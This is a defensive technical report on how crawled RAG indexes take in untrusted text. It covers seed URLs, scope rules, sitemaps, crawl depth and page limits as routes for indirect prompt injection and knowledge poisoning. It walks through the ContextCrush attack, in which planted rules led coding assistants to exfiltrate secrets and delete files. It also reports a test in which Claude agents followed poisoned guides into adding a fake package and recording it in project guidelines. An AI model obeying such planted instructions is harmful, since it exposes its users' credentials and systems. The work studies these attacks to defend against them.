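# Crawling Websites into a RAG Index: Seed URLs, Crawl Depth and External Links as Attack Surface

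## How a website becomes a retrieval index

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model. Software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to a question, then gives the model the question and the passages, and the model answers using them. A research team at Facebook (now Meta) introduced the method in 2020 (Mu, Hu et al., *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026). RAG addresses two weaknesses of language models. Their training data goes out of date, and they may produce plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, when they lack knowledge.

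The index is a searchable store of chunks, which are passages cut from pages. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that RAG lets a system's internal knowledge change without retraining the model. This is convenient for the operator and equally convenient for anyone else who can change the index.

For product documentation, filling an index with a crawler, a program that fetches web pages and follows their links, is usually less work than uploading files one at a time, because documentation changes with every release and is already at public addresses that an answer can cite. The network company Cloudflare indexed ten of its own sites this way, including its documentation, blog and community forum. Duarte, Teles and Wang explain in *Cloudflare AI Search* that the purpose was to give coding assistants current, cited documentation instead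 of stale training data. Each index took a single command to create. In August 2026, Cloudflare AI Search stopped requiring every site to publish a sitemap (a file listing its pages for crawlers) and added a mode that discovers pages without one (InfoQ, 2026). RunLLM, which sells an assistant for documentation questions, "strongly" recommends in its *Web crawler* guide that customers crawl every page reachable from the starting address, within a domain prefix that they set.

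A person setting up a crawler picks a starting address and a few rules, rather than picking each document as they would with uploads. Which other pages are indexed depends on links that other people may have written.

### An example site

Suppose a software company owns example.com and points a crawler at `https://docs.example.com/product/`. That address is the seed URL, the place where the crawl starts. The company's own technical writers maintain every page under that path, but those pages link to four places where other people write:

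- a user forum on community.example.com, where anyone with an account can post;
- a PDF integration guide on a partner company's host;
- a code repository with sample programs, which accepts contributions from outside developers;
- a tutorial on a third-party blog.

The forum and the documentation share a registrable domain, example.com, which is the part of their host names that one party registers. The other three addresses are outside it, so links to them are external links. The company could have good reasons to index all four. A forum thread may hold the only answer to an odd error message, and the partner's PDF may be the only full account of the integration. Cloudflare's real setup is similar in one respect, as Duarte and colleagues show a single query that searches both the community forum and the official documentation.

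### The crawl loop

The crawler keeps a queue of URLs it has not yet visited. Each entry contains a URL and its depth, the number of links followed from a seed to reach it. At the start, the queue holds only the seeds, at depth 0.

```
queue  = [(url, 0) for url in seeds]
seen   = set(seeds)
stored = 0

while queue is not empty and stored < page_limit:
    url, depth = take the first entry from queue
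    if robots_txt_disallows(url):
        continue
    page = fetch(url)
    save_for_indexing(page)
    stored = stored + 1
    if depth < max_depth:
        for link in links_on(page):
            if link not in seen and in_scope(link):
                add link to seen
                append (link, depth + 1) to queue
```

`in_scope` is the scope rule, which decides whether the crawler may fetch a discovered link. A strict rule admits only addresses on the seed's host and under the seed's path. Looser rules admit the whole host, every host under the registrable domain, or any host. `max_depth` is the crawl depth, the largest number of hops the crawler will follow.

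Commercial crawlers follow this plan with variations. AWS's *Web Crawler* describes one with settings for depth, scope and the number of links to follow from each page. Cloudflare's *Parse types* describes a discovery mode that has a page limit and, by default, queues URLs from sitemaps as well as links.

In the example, the crawler fetches the product page and finds links to `docs.example.com/product/install/` and a forum thread. The first link passes even the strictest scope rule, but the second passes only if the rule allows other hosts under example.com. If it does, the thread joins the queue at depth 1, its text goes into the index, and every link that users have posted in it becomes a candidate at depth 2. The loop collects both text and links from each page without checking who wrote them.

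Each run of the crawler is called a sync. Later syncs add new pages, update changed ones and remove those no longer on the site. The index therefore picks up changes to the site automatically, including edits that nobody at the company has read.

### From stored page to answer

Cloudflare's *Website* guide describes a choice between downloading a page's raw HTML and first loading the page in a headless browser, which runs its JavaScript without a screen. The two methods can yield different text from the same address. The software then converts the result into plain text, which Cloudflare formats as Markdown to keep headings and lists as light markup. Cloudflare's *How AI Search works* also describes a step in which object detection and a vision model turn each image into text for the index.

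The next step is to split each page into chunks. Mu and colleagues describe a trade-off in chunk size: overly large chunks scatter the model's attention, while overly small ones can split an idea. Neighbouring chunks often overlap, and Duarte and colleagues assume an overlap of roughly 10% in a worked pricing example. Chunking also matters for security because it can remove context that helps readers judge a claim. A reader on the forum sees a username, a date and perhaps three people disagreeing underneath, but a chunk from the middle of that page may contain only one confidently worded paragraph.

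An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors close to each other. When a user asks a question, the same model converts the question. If **q** is the vector of the question and **c** the vector of a chunk, a common measure of their closeness is the cosine similarity:

cos(**q**, **c**) = (**q** · **c**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**c**‖)

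The retriever returns the *k* chunks with the highest scores, the "top *k*". Many systems refine this ranking. Cloudflare's can run a keyword search in parallel and merge the two rankings, and a reranking model can then reorder the list by evaluating the question together with each chunk. Cloudflare's sample code limits the results to ten. The software then places the question and the remaining chunks in one prompt, and the language model writes the answer.

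A similarity score measures how well a chunk matches a question, but not whether the chunk came from the company's technical writers or from a forum account opened this morning. For the ranking to reflect that difference, the operator has to store each chunk's source and make the retriever use it.

### What robots.txt does

Before fetching pages from a host, a well-behaved crawler reads a file named robots.txt at the host's top level. Martijn Koster defined the convention in 1994 so that site owners could tell automated visitors which paths to leave alone. *RFC 9309*, the standard for the convention, describes rules that crawlers are "requested to honor" and adds that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". It also warns that listing a path in the file makes the path public.

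Under the standard, a crawler may fetch anything on the host if its request for robots.txt returns an error in the 400 range, such as "not found". If the request returns a server error in the 500 range, the crawler must assume that everything is off limits. AWS's crawler is stricter than the standard requires and treats a missing file as a ban. Cloudflare records a disallowed page as blocked and keeps it out of the index.

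None of this protects the index from bad content, because robots.txt is meant to help site owners keep crawlers out. Each host has its own file, so the blog's owner writes the rules for the blog, and an owner who wants to plant a page will allow crawlers to fetch it. The file on community.example.com is more useful to the company, which can block its own crawler from whole sections of the forum. But if the file allows a thread, the crawler can fetch every post in it.

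### Planted instructions and planted facts

Someone who gets text into an index can use it for indirect prompt injection, which places instructions in content that a model will read, in the hope that the model obeys them as if they came from its user or operator. NIST explains that the attack is possible because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. It compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, an attack in which text meant as data runs as a database command. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a survey, adds that RAG increases the risk because the system automatically inserts retrieved documents into the prompt.

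In one harmless case, Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, added a line to a LinkedIn profile asking any language model that read it to include a recipe for flan in its message. NDTV reported that a recruiter then sent Mattis a message with a job opportunity and a full flan recipe. The security foundation OWASP put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, for the third year in a row, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* noted that relatively few incidents had been recorded.

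Knowledge poisoning plants false statements in an index so that the system retrieves them and repeats them as fact. In a harmless example, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and cited a contest in South Dakota. He described the test in the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both repeated the claim. It also notes that almost nobody searches for the topic, so a single page could easily dominate it. A single page can often dominate narrow questions about a product too, for example when no other page in the index mentions a certain error code.

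Neither case involved a company's documentation index, but they show why a defender should distinguish between the two attacks. A filter that looks for commands addressed to a model could flag Mattis's profile, but it would miss a false ranking written as an ordinary article, because the article contains no such commands. To catch the false ranking, somebody has to know that the contest never took place.

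Researchers do not use the terms "prompt injection" and "poisoning" consistently. NIST classifies knowledge base poisoning under indirect prompt injection, while *DenialRAG* (2026) and Mu and colleagues treat the two as different threats. *CleanBase* (2026), which is about detecting malicious documents in an index, uses "prompt injection" for attacks on RAG systems generally. Success rates reported for "prompt injection" in one paper and "poisoning" in another may therefore describe much the same attack.

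### Four positions for an attacker

Published attacks mostly start from a point at which the hostile page is in the index, or is certain to get there. The chance that an attack succeeds has three factors:

P(success) = P(indexed) × P(retrieved | indexed) × P(effect | retrieved)

Poisoning experiments measure the second and third factors. *ToxicRAG* (2026) assumes the attacker can add one document for each target question and treats whether any real deployment would allow this as out of scope. In *Confundo* (2026), the attacker can only prepare documents and cannot query the target system, but the system does ingest those documents. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) builds the assumption into its formal definition, in which the attacker acts only by injecting documents into the knowledge base. For a crawled index, the first factor depends on the crawler's settings and on what the attacker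 controls, and there are four positions to consider.

The owner of a crawled site controls everything the crawler receives from it, including the text, links, sitemap and robots.txt. A malicious owner can add pages up to the limits of the crawl and can rewrite or delete old ones. Crawlers also identify themselves by name, so the server can send them a version of a page that human visitors never see. In the example, the company owns the documentation site, so only an insider or an intruder could do this. If a team crawls a supplier's documentation, the supplier could do it too. The number of malicious pages also matters. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of layered defences, notes that once an attacker's documents fill more than half of the top *k* results, such as six out of ten, most of what the model reads is poisoned.

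A contributor controls only part of a page, such as a forum post, a wiki edit or a file in the code repository. Contributors normally cannot change robots.txt or the site's navigation, and on a forum they cannot change other people's posts. But contributing is easy. *TriShieldRAG* counts anyone who can edit a shared wiki page as an attacker who needs no inside access. On community.example.com, contributors' text also appears under the company's own registrable domain, so a scope rule that allows the domain also allows their text. The crawler queues any links they post under the same rules as links from employees.

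The partner and the blogger own sites that a crawled page links to. Each controls everything on their own host, but not whether the crawler visits. It visits only if a page it reads links to the site and its scope rule allows external hosts. Cloudflare's crawler, for example, does not allow them unless the customer turns the option on. Once the blog is in scope, the blogger's links are candidates too, and if enough depth remains, the crawl can reach sites that nobody at example.com has heard of.

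The fourth attacker controls nothing when the company sets up the crawl but takes over a crawled address later. NIST describes this method for training data, where a publisher releases a dataset as a list of URLs, some of the domains come up for sale, and a buyer replaces the content behind them. A crawled index has the same weakness if the blogger stops paying for the domain and the attacker buys it. The link from docs.example.com still works, any rule that admitted the blog still admits it, and a review at set-up would have found an ordinary tutorial. The crawler can then collect the new owner's text at the next sync. This attacker can also replace a correct document that was already in the index, which the threat model of *ToxicRAG* excludes.

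## Seed URLs, sitemaps and who may add a source

The choice of seed URL is the main trust decision in a crawl, because crawlers define their scope rules relative to it. "Same host" means the same host as the seed. AWS offers three scopes for the crawler in Amazon Bedrock, its service for building AI applications. With `https://docs.example.com/product/` as the seed, they work out as follows:

| Page | Same host and path (default) | Same host | Same primary domain |
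|---|---|---|---|
| docs.example.com/product/install/ | in | in | in |
| docs.example.com/archive/ | out | in | in |
| a thread on community.example.com | out | out | in |
| the tutorial on the third-party blog | out | out | out |

If a colleague adds `https://community.example.com/` as a second seed, every forum thread passes even the strictest scope rule, because every thread is on that seed's host and under its path.

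AWS lets a customer enter up to ten seed URLs. One ordinary reason to add more is that a sync sometimes indexes only the seed page, because the site's menus depend on JavaScript that the crawler does not trigger. AWS suggests fixing this by providing more seeds or a sitemap.

Small differences in how someone types an address can also change how much of a site is included. Microsoft lets people who build AI agents name a public website as a source, which the agent searches through Bing instead of crawling. Entering `www.fabrikam.com` leaves out `news.fabrikam.com`, while entering `fabrikam.com` includes both. If a company has a forum on a subdomain, leaving off the "www" could add the whole forum. Microsoft advises against using forums as sources, though its stated concern is nonsensical or inappropriate answers rather than attacks.

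### Proof of ownership and a customer's word

Cloudflare accepts a website as a source only if the customer has already added its domain to the same Cloudflare account. AWS relies on customers to confirm that they are authorized to crawl a domain, and under the setup instructions in its *Crawl web pages for your knowledge base*, they do so by entering a source URL. AWS's newer guide also makes permission a condition of use, but describes no technical check.

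Cloudflare's rule is stricter than AWS's about where a crawl can start. It stops an operator from entering a misspelled or lookalike domain that belongs to someone else. It also stops example.com's team from using the third-party blog as a seed, whereas AWS would accept the blog if the team had permission to crawl it.

But Cloudflare applies the ownership requirement only to the source URL. If the customer turns on external links, every linked site becomes a candidate for crawling at once, including those on domains outside the account, where the crawler identifies itself as `Cloudflare-AI-Search-External`. AWS's three scopes include no option for pages on unrelated sites, so a team that wants the blog has to decide on that particular site and enter it as a seed.

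Other vendors ask for different kinds of proof. By default, the search company Algolia compares the domain of the customer's verified email address with the domain of the site, according to Algolia's *Create new crawlers*. If the two domains differ, the customer can put a code in a page's HTML, a separate file, robots.txt or the domain's DNS records. A verified email address shows that someone has a mailbox at the company, and a code in one page shows that they can edit that page. Changing a DNS record requires control over the domain's settings, which is stronger evidence of ownership.

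Google Cloud's *Verify website domains* describes a check that customers must pass before they can use advanced website indexing. Verifying one address covers the entire domain, so a customer who has verified `www.mysite.com/abc` can later add `www.mysite.com/def` without another check. The verification remains valid even if the customer stops owning the domain. A customer who does not own a site can ask the owner to approve the connection, and could do this for the partner's integration guide. The partner would then have consented to indexing, but nobody would have reviewed the guide.

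These checks cover the right to crawl a site, but they don't establish who wrote the text on its pages. InfoQ reproduces a sample command that creates a Cloudflare index with `https://community.cloudflare.com` as its source. Cloudflare owns that domain, so the seed would pass any ownership test, but the site is a forum where users write the posts.

Access to the crawler's settings also needs protection. *Security of web scraping*, a guide from the open-source crawling library Crawlee, warns against letting untrusted callers submit arbitrary start URLs. It recommends keeping a list of allowed hosts and rejecting all other URLs before they reach the queue. A company could use a similar list to let staff freely add pages from known documentation sites and to send any new host to a reviewer.

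The reviewer should also consider who will be able to read the indexed text. AWS's crawler can sign in to protected sites and reach internal ones, but it does not carry over permissions for individual documents. Anyone with access to the knowledge base can retrieve all the indexed text, so a seed on an internal wiki could expose pages that some of those users are not allowed to open directly.

### Sitemaps as seed lists

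A sitemap is effectively a list of seed URLs that a site provides to the crawler. In Cloudflare's default mode, the crawler reads the site's sitemaps and does not follow links, so the sitemaps determine which pages it considers. This mode has no depth limit.

Someone who can edit the sitemap can add a page that nothing else links to, so a reviewer who clicks through the site would never find it. The editor can also give the page a high `<priority>` value. Cloudflare indexes pages in priority order, so if the index reaches its file limit, planted pages could take the place of real ones. Cloudflare also uses the `<lastmod>` date to decide whether to fetch a page again.

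More people may be able to add a source than the operator expects. Publishing software often generates the sitemap from existing pages, in which case anyone who can publish a page can add an entry without editing the file. Anyone who controls robots.txt can add a whole sitemap, because Cloudflare's crawler looks there for a list of sitemaps. In the default mode, a customer can prevent this by naming up to five sitemaps for the crawler to use instead of the ones it discovers. Cloudflare's path filters apply to every crawl, and the crawler never fetches a page they exclude.

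According to the sitemap protocol's official *Frequently asked questions*, every address in a sitemap must be on the same host as the file, and a sitemap in a folder can list only pages under that folder. The folder rule is based on the assumption that anyone allowed to upload a sitemap to a folder may also describe the pages there.

Search engines later added an exception for owners of several hosts. Koppula (2008) explained in *Cross-submissions via robots.txt on Sitemaps.org* that one host can store the sitemap for another if the second host's robots.txt points to it. That reference counts as proof that the second host's owner agreed. Google's *Build and submit a sitemap* still describes the folder restriction, with an exception for sitemaps submitted through Search Console, Google's tool for site owners.

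A crawler follows these rules only if its developers built them in, and some did not. Crawlee's Python version used to accept sitemap entries and robots.txt sitemap addresses regardless of the host they pointed to, according to GCVE's *GHSA-3R75-XC34-5F44* (2026). A sitemap on one site could send the crawler to a different site or to a machine inside the operator's network. The second case is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chooses. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-46497* (2026), version 1.7.0 fixed the flaw and there is no known exploitation. Crawlee now applies its default same-hostname test to sitemap entries as well as links.

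The sitemap loader in LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, restricts pages to the sitemap's own domain by default, unless the sitemap is a local file. But a sitemap can list other sitemaps, and the loader checked the addresses of pages but not those of nested sitemaps, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-72848 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws. An attacker who could edit the sitemap could point a nested entry at an internal address, and the response would appear among the loaded documents. MITRE's record of the flaw (2026) lists versions up to 0.4.2 as affected and shows that a proof of concept exists. The security company VulnCheck tagged the product as unsupported when it assigned the flaw its official number, so users cannot count on a fix.

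A stricter test compares each sitemap entry with the full start address. In an example from ServiceNow's *Configure crawl settings for a Webcrawler external content connector*, a crawl that starts at `https://example.com/mysite` accepts `/mysite/a` from the sitemap and ignores `/othersite/c` on the same host.

AWS accepts up to three sitemaps instead of seed URLs, but it defines its scopes relative to a seed URL and does not explain how they apply to URLs from a sitemap. An operator can test this by putting a page on a second host that the company owns, listing it in a test sitemap, running a sync and checking whether the page appears in the index. Because of the LangChain flaw, the operator should also include a nested sitemap on the second host and check that host's server logs for a request for it.

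### Seeds on shared documentation hosts

Many projects publish their documentation on a hosting service such as Read the Docs, which gives them subdomains of readthedocs.io, instead of on their own domain. If the company's documentation were at `example.readthedocs.io`, the neighbouring subdomains would belong to strangers. A same-host rule would exclude those subdomains, but a rule that admits subdomains might include them, depending on whether the crawler treats readthedocs.io as one owner's domain.

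Other services put all their customers on one host and separate them by path, as in `hosting.example/acme/`. The same-host rule is dangerous there because it admits every customer on the service, so the operator needs a rule that also checks the path. A setting that works on one service can therefore be unsafe after a move to another.

The crawler still has to find a neighbour's page through a link or a sitemap. Where customers share a host and are separated by path, a sitemap at the root might list every customer's pages. ServiceNow would reject the neighbours' pages because it compares URLs with the start address, while Crawlee's same-hostname test would accept them.

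Sitemaps on shared hosts can also list pages on other hosts for good reasons. One of LangChain's code samples reads a sitemap from `langchain.readthedocs.io` and selects pages on `api.python.langchain.com`. A same-host test would reject those pages, which gives the operator a reason to turn the test off. Allowing that one host by name would admit them without opening the crawl to every other address in the sitemap.

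Proving ownership is awkward here because the company controls its pages but not the domain. Cloudflare's rule in effect requires the company to move the documentation to its own domain. Algolia's *Domain verification issue* tells the customer to ask support to add the domain manually if the platform does not let them edit robots.txt or the site is not at the root of its host.

Many hosting services let a company use a custom address such as `docs.example.com`, which gives the company a host to itself and makes a same-host rule safe again. If the company leaves the service, it has to remove the DNS record, because someone else may be able to claim the abandoned subdomain.

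### ContextCrush

Some documentation services let outsiders submit sources. A developer who connects a coding assistant to such a service gets a ready-made index but also relies on the service's decisions about whom to trust.

Context7, a popular service run by the software company Upstash, supplies coding assistants with current documentation for software libraries. It does this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to tools and data. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports more than 8 million downloads. A library's maintainer could add "custom rules", instructions meant to help assistants interpret the documentation.

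Researchers at Noma Security found that Context7 passed these rules to assistants exactly as the maintainer had written them. They called the flaw ContextCrush and demonstrated an attack in four steps:

1. The attacker registers a library on Context7 with a GitHub account.
2. The attacker puts malicious instructions in the library's custom rules.
3. A developer asks a coding assistant about the library, and the assistant requests its documentation from Context7.
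4. Context7 returns the documentation and the rules together, and the assistant carries out the instructions with its permissions on the developer's machine.

In the demonstration, the assistant searched for files that hold passwords and keys, sent their contents to a repository the attacker controlled, and then deleted local files as a supposed cleanup. The attack required no contact with the developer, but it worked only if the developer asked about the attacker's library.

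Noma reported the flaw to Upstash on February 18, 2026. Upstash released a fix on February 23 that sanitizes the rules and adds other safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine reported no evidence of exploitation in real attacks.

The magazine called the flaw critical, while NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026) lists VulnCheck's severity score of 6.4 out of 10, or medium. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* lists the score's components, which rate the damage to Context7 itself as none and the damage to connected systems as high. The second rating is the relevant one for a developer whose assistant has access to passwords.

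Upstash's *Inside Context7's Quality Stack* (2025), published about ten weeks before Noma's report, describes a model that scans each code snippet for injected instructions and blocks the snippet when its confidence is high. But the custom rules reached assistants unfiltered. An operator who adds a filter to an index should list every field that reaches the assistant, including descriptions and metadata, and check that the filter covers each one.

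Context7 also gives each source a reputation score, which the assistant receives when it chooses between libraries. Upstash calculates the score from the age of the organization behind the source and its number of repositories, stars, followers and contributors. For documentation websites, Upstash also counts referrals. Copies of other people's repositories get a lower score.

Upstash illustrates the problem with two entries for Next.js, a popular web framework. One came from Vercel, the company that makes Next.js, and the other from a personal account that had copied the repository. Both scored 82.2 on a benchmark in which language models grade how well a source answers common questions. Only the reputation score distinguished them. It was high for Vercel's entry and low for the copy.

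This helps against impostors, but the score rates the organization, not the text it submits. An intruder who takes over a respected account inherits its reputation. Noma's researchers also warned that attackers can manipulate popularity and trust signals.

### The Context Hub demonstration

Context Hub, a similar service that the AI researcher Andrew Ng introduced, uses human review. Contributors propose documents on GitHub, and maintainers decide whether to merge them. In March 2026, the developer Mickey Shmueli tested what would happen if a malicious document got through, and published the results on the LAP Blog in *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*.

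Shmueli wrote two guides, one for connecting bank accounts through Plaid and one for taking payments through Stripe. Both included instructions to install a package that did not exist and instructions for the coding agent to record it as a requirement in CLAUDE.md, a file of project guidelines that the agent reads in later sessions. Shmueli served the guides from a local copy of Context Hub and uploaded nothing to the public registry.

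The agent was Claude Code, running three of Anthropic's models. Shmueli ran each model 40 times per guide, ten times at each of four effort levels. The table gives the number of runs out of 40 with each outcome:

| Outcome | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaid: fake package in code or install list | 40 | 21 | 0 |
| Plaid: fake package in CLAUDE.md | 35 | 23 | 0 |
| Plaid: agent warned the developer | 0 | 19 | 30 |
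| Stripe: fake package in code or install list | 40 | 14 | 0 |
| Stripe: fake package in CLAUDE.md | 36 | 23 | 15 |
| Stripe: agent warned the developer | 0 | 19 | 9 |

Haiku, the smallest of the three, added the package every time and never warned the developer. Sonnet sometimes warned about the package but added it in the same run. Opus never put it in the code, but in 15 of the Stripe runs it wrote the package into the project guidelines, where other developers and their agents would receive the false requirement with the rest of the project. Opus did this once in ten runs at low effort and four times at maximum, so more effort did not reliably prevent it.

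The setup favoured the attack because Shmueli's instructions told the agent to consult Context Hub before writing code and to follow the setup steps in the documentation. Shmueli also develops a competing tool, but discloses this in the post and gives the full counts. No malicious code ran because the package did not exist. A real attacker would publish a package under that name and wait for a developer to install it.

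The experiment also skipped the maintainers' review, so it does not show how likely a poisoned guide is to enter the registry. Shmueli's evidence is indirect. Maintainers often merged documentation proposals within hours but had not reviewed three proposed security fixes. This suggests that they review in a hurry, but only an attempted submission could show whether a maintainer would notice an unfamiliar package in a Stripe guide.

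Contributors to Context Hub could label their own documents "official". Shmueli recommends replacing the label with cryptographic proof that the contributor owns the relevant domain. This proof would be more useful on Context Hub than on a company's own forum, because a reader of a Stripe guide needs to know whether Stripe published it. It would not help with the many guides that volunteers write for other companies' products, and someone would still have to review those.

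## Crawl depth, page limits and the number of pages exposed

For a given set of seeds, the size of a crawl depends mostly on how many hops the crawler may go from a seed and how many pages it may store. Operators tend to choose these limits based on cost and running time, but the limits also determine how many pages an attacker could use to get text into the index.

### An upper bound on the pages reached

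Suppose a crawler follows at most *b* links from each page and goes at most *d* hops from one seed. The seed is the only page at depth 0. It leads to at most *b* pages at depth 1, and each of those leads to at most *b* more, which makes at most *b*² pages at depth 2. Adding up the levels gives a bound on the number of pages *N*:

N ≤ 1 + b + b² + … + b^d

AWS documents two Bedrock crawlers. By default, the newer one follows up to 100 links per page and goes two hops deep, so each seed can lead to at most 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 pages. A sample configuration in the same guide goes one hop deeper, which raises the maximum to 1,010,101. At the sample's rate of 50 URLs a minute, fetching that many pages would take 14 days.

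If a customer sets the depth to 0, the crawler fetches only the addresses the customer entered. At the other extreme, a customer can allow 1,000 links per page and ten hops. The upper bound on the number of pages is then a 31-digit number, too large to restrict anything in practice. The guide lists no separate cap on total pages.

Most real sites stay far below the bound because their pages link to each other. If a site has 400 pages and the same 80-link menu on every page, the seed gives the crawler 80 new addresses, but each of those pages repeats the menu and adds only a few links of its own. AWS's crawler discards repeated URLs, the scope rule removes others, and eventually the crawler runs out of pages. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) crawled a small test site built from real web text, and the crawler had nothing left to fetch after 395 requests.

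The bound is more realistic for sites that generate pages on request. Baeza-Yates and Castillo, in *Crawling the Infinite Web*, give the example of a calendar with a "next month" link. A person soon realizes that there are no events 50 years from now, but a crawler can keep following the link. In their crawl of the Chilean web, the number of static pages peaked two or three links deep, while the number of generated pages kept growing with depth.

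A low depth limit works well against a calendar, where each hop adds only one month, but badly against faceted navigation, the filters that let a visitor narrow a list by product, version or size. Suppose a downloads page has filters for 10 products, 20 versions and 5 operating systems, and a visitor can leave any of them unset. That makes 11 × 21 × 6 = 1,386 addresses, all within three clicks of the unfiltered page. Google's *Crawling December* (2024) calls faceted navigation "by far the most common source of overcrawl issues" that site owners report. Google's *Managing crawling of faceted navigation URLs* recommends keeping crawlers out by blocking the filter parameters in robots.txt or putting the filters after a `#` in the address.

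An operator can also start a very large crawl by mistake. In a thread on AWS's user forum, *Unable to Stop Running Sync Job in AWS Bedrock Knowledge Base*, a customer describes entering two Wikipedia articles as seeds and setting a scope that covered the whole host. The customer found no way to stop the sync and deleted the search index to make it fail, which took a couple of hours. Another customer's crawl had found 14,900 items by the time they removed its permissions.

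### The chance of including an outsider's page

Let *p* be the share of pages on which outsiders can write. If every page has the same independent chance of being open, the probability that a crawl of *n* pages includes at least one open page is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) detected comments on 3.4% of pages in a sample of the general web, which gives a rough value for *p*. With *p* = 0.034, the probability is about 50% for 20 pages and 97% for 100. For the 10,101 pages of Bedrock's default bound, it is practically 100%.

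These results are oversimplified because open pages cluster by site. Comments are usually a feature of a site's publishing software, and Graf and colleagues found WordPress on 85.2% of pages with comments. If a site's pages were either all open or all closed, the chance of including open pages would depend on the number of sites crawled. A crawl of one randomly chosen site would have a 3.4% chance, however many pages it fetched, and a crawl of five sites would have about a 16% chance. The average would still be 3.4 open pages per 100, but most crawls of a single site would contain none and a few would contain hundreds.

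The general web is also a poor guide to any particular documentation site. In the example, *p* is 0 for the product documentation and close to 1 for the forum, so their average would be wrong for both.

Counting the open pages is better than estimating their number. Cloudflare, for instance, lets a customer list every page it has stored from a website, and sorting that list by host would reveal a cluster of forum threads at once. A reviewer could also check a random sample of pages. The formula works much better for this because random sampling largely removes the clustering problem. In a large index where 3.4% of pages are open, a reviewer who checks 20 random pages has a 50% chance of missing all the open ones. With 100 pages, the chance falls to 3%.

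### Why depth says little about trust

A page's depth does not depend on who wrote it. Suppose every documentation page on the example site has a "Community" link in its header. The forum's front page is then one hop from the seed, and the threads listed there are two hops away. The reference manual's page for a single function is at depth 4, reached from the product page through the reference index, a module page and a class page. If the scope rule admits the forum, a crawl with a depth of 2 collects forum threads but misses the most detailed pages of the manual. Raising the depth to 4 brings in those pages, but also lets the crawler follow links that users have posted in the threads.

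Forums often list their newest threads first, so a shallow crawl collects the posts that moderators have had the least time to check. An old thread with a well-tested answer may be dozens of "next page" clicks away. When the seed is a forum, as in the Cloudflare command that InfoQ reproduces, the newest threads may be one hop from the start.

There is a sensible argument for shallow crawls, but it is based on what people read on a site, not on who can write to it. Baeza-Yates and Castillo studied visitor logs from 13 websites to find out how deep a search engine needs to crawl. In the simplest model that fitted most of the sites well, a visitor goes one level deeper with probability *q* and otherwise leaves or starts again. The share of page views within *k* hops of the visitor's entry page is 1 − q^(k+1). With *q* = 0.55, a typical value for the sites without blogs, three hops cover about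 91% of views. They concluded that a crawler can reach 90% of the pages people visit by going only three to five clicks deep.

Cloudflare's default depth of 5 fits this finding, although customers can set any depth up to 100,000. But a documentation assistant is often most useful for questions about pages that few people visit, such as one explaining a rare error code. On the two blogs in the study, 90% of visits were within six or seven clicks, deeper than on most of the other sites. An operator who matched crawl depth to readers' habits would therefore crawl deeper into blogs, where outsiders are more likely to write.

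A depth limit restricts what an attacker can do with a link. With a limit of 2, the crawler stores a forum thread at depth 2 but does not follow the links in it. The attacker can still put false statements in the thread.

### What happens at a page limit

A page limit restricts the crawl more directly than depth, but crawlers react differently when they reach it.

In Bedrock's older crawler, the customer sets a maximum of between 1 and 25,000 pages. If the source has more pages than that, the whole sync fails and the crawler ingests nothing, according to AWS. Anyone who can add pages within the scope could use this to freeze the index. Suppose the company sets a maximum of 5,000 and the crawl normally finds 4,800 pages, including the forum. An attacker who posts 201 new threads within the crawler's reach would make every later sync fail until somebody deleted threads, narrowed the scope or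 raised the maximum. The assistant would presumably keep answering from the last successful sync, so corrections to the documentation would not reach its users.

This attack is inferred from the documented behaviour, and AWS does not report any cases of it. A failed sync also helps the defender, because it is easy to notice and keeps the attacker's new threads out of the index.

Cloudflare says its crawler has a page limit and "indexes the first pages it visits until it reaches that cap". In discovery mode, the customer can set the cap up to 100,000 pages, but other limits may apply first. On the free plan, for example, the crawler fetches at most 500 pages a day, according to Cloudflare's *Limits & pricing*.

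With this rule, the order of the crawl decides which pages get in, and added pages can crowd out others. The crawl loop from the start of this report works through its queue level by level, an order called breadth-first. With a limit of 1,000 pages, it might find the following:

| Depth | Pages found | Pages stored | Pages stored after 200 are added at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
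| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 3 | 300 | 300 | 500 |
| 4 (reference manual) | 900 | 239 | 39 |

An attacker could produce the results in the last column by posting 200 threads and linking to all of them from one thread on the forum's front page. This would remove most of the manual from the index without changing any of its pages.

Breadth-first order is otherwise a reasonable choice. In *Breadth-first search crawling yields high-quality pages*, Najork and Wiener (2001) examined a crawl of 328 million pages and found that this order tends to reach high-quality pages early. But they measured quality by PageRank, a score based on links between pages. On the example site, a forum page could score well just because the header of every documentation page links to it.

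Cloudflare does not specify the exact order in which its crawler visits pages, so an operator cannot predict from the documentation which pages a crawl will miss if it stops at the limit. According to Cloudflare, the index keeps pages from earlier syncs that such a crawl did not reach. Crowding-out would therefore mainly affect a first sync and newly published pages. An existing manual page would remain, but possibly in an outdated version.

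The cloud provider DigitalOcean caps its crawler at 5,500 pages to prevent excessively large indexing jobs. Its documentation does not explain which pages the crawler fetches on a larger site. The crawler also obeys any "crawl delay" in a site's robots.txt, which sets the minimum number of seconds between requests. At a delay of 10 seconds, 1,000 pages take at least 2.8 hours, and 5,500 pages take more than 15 hours.

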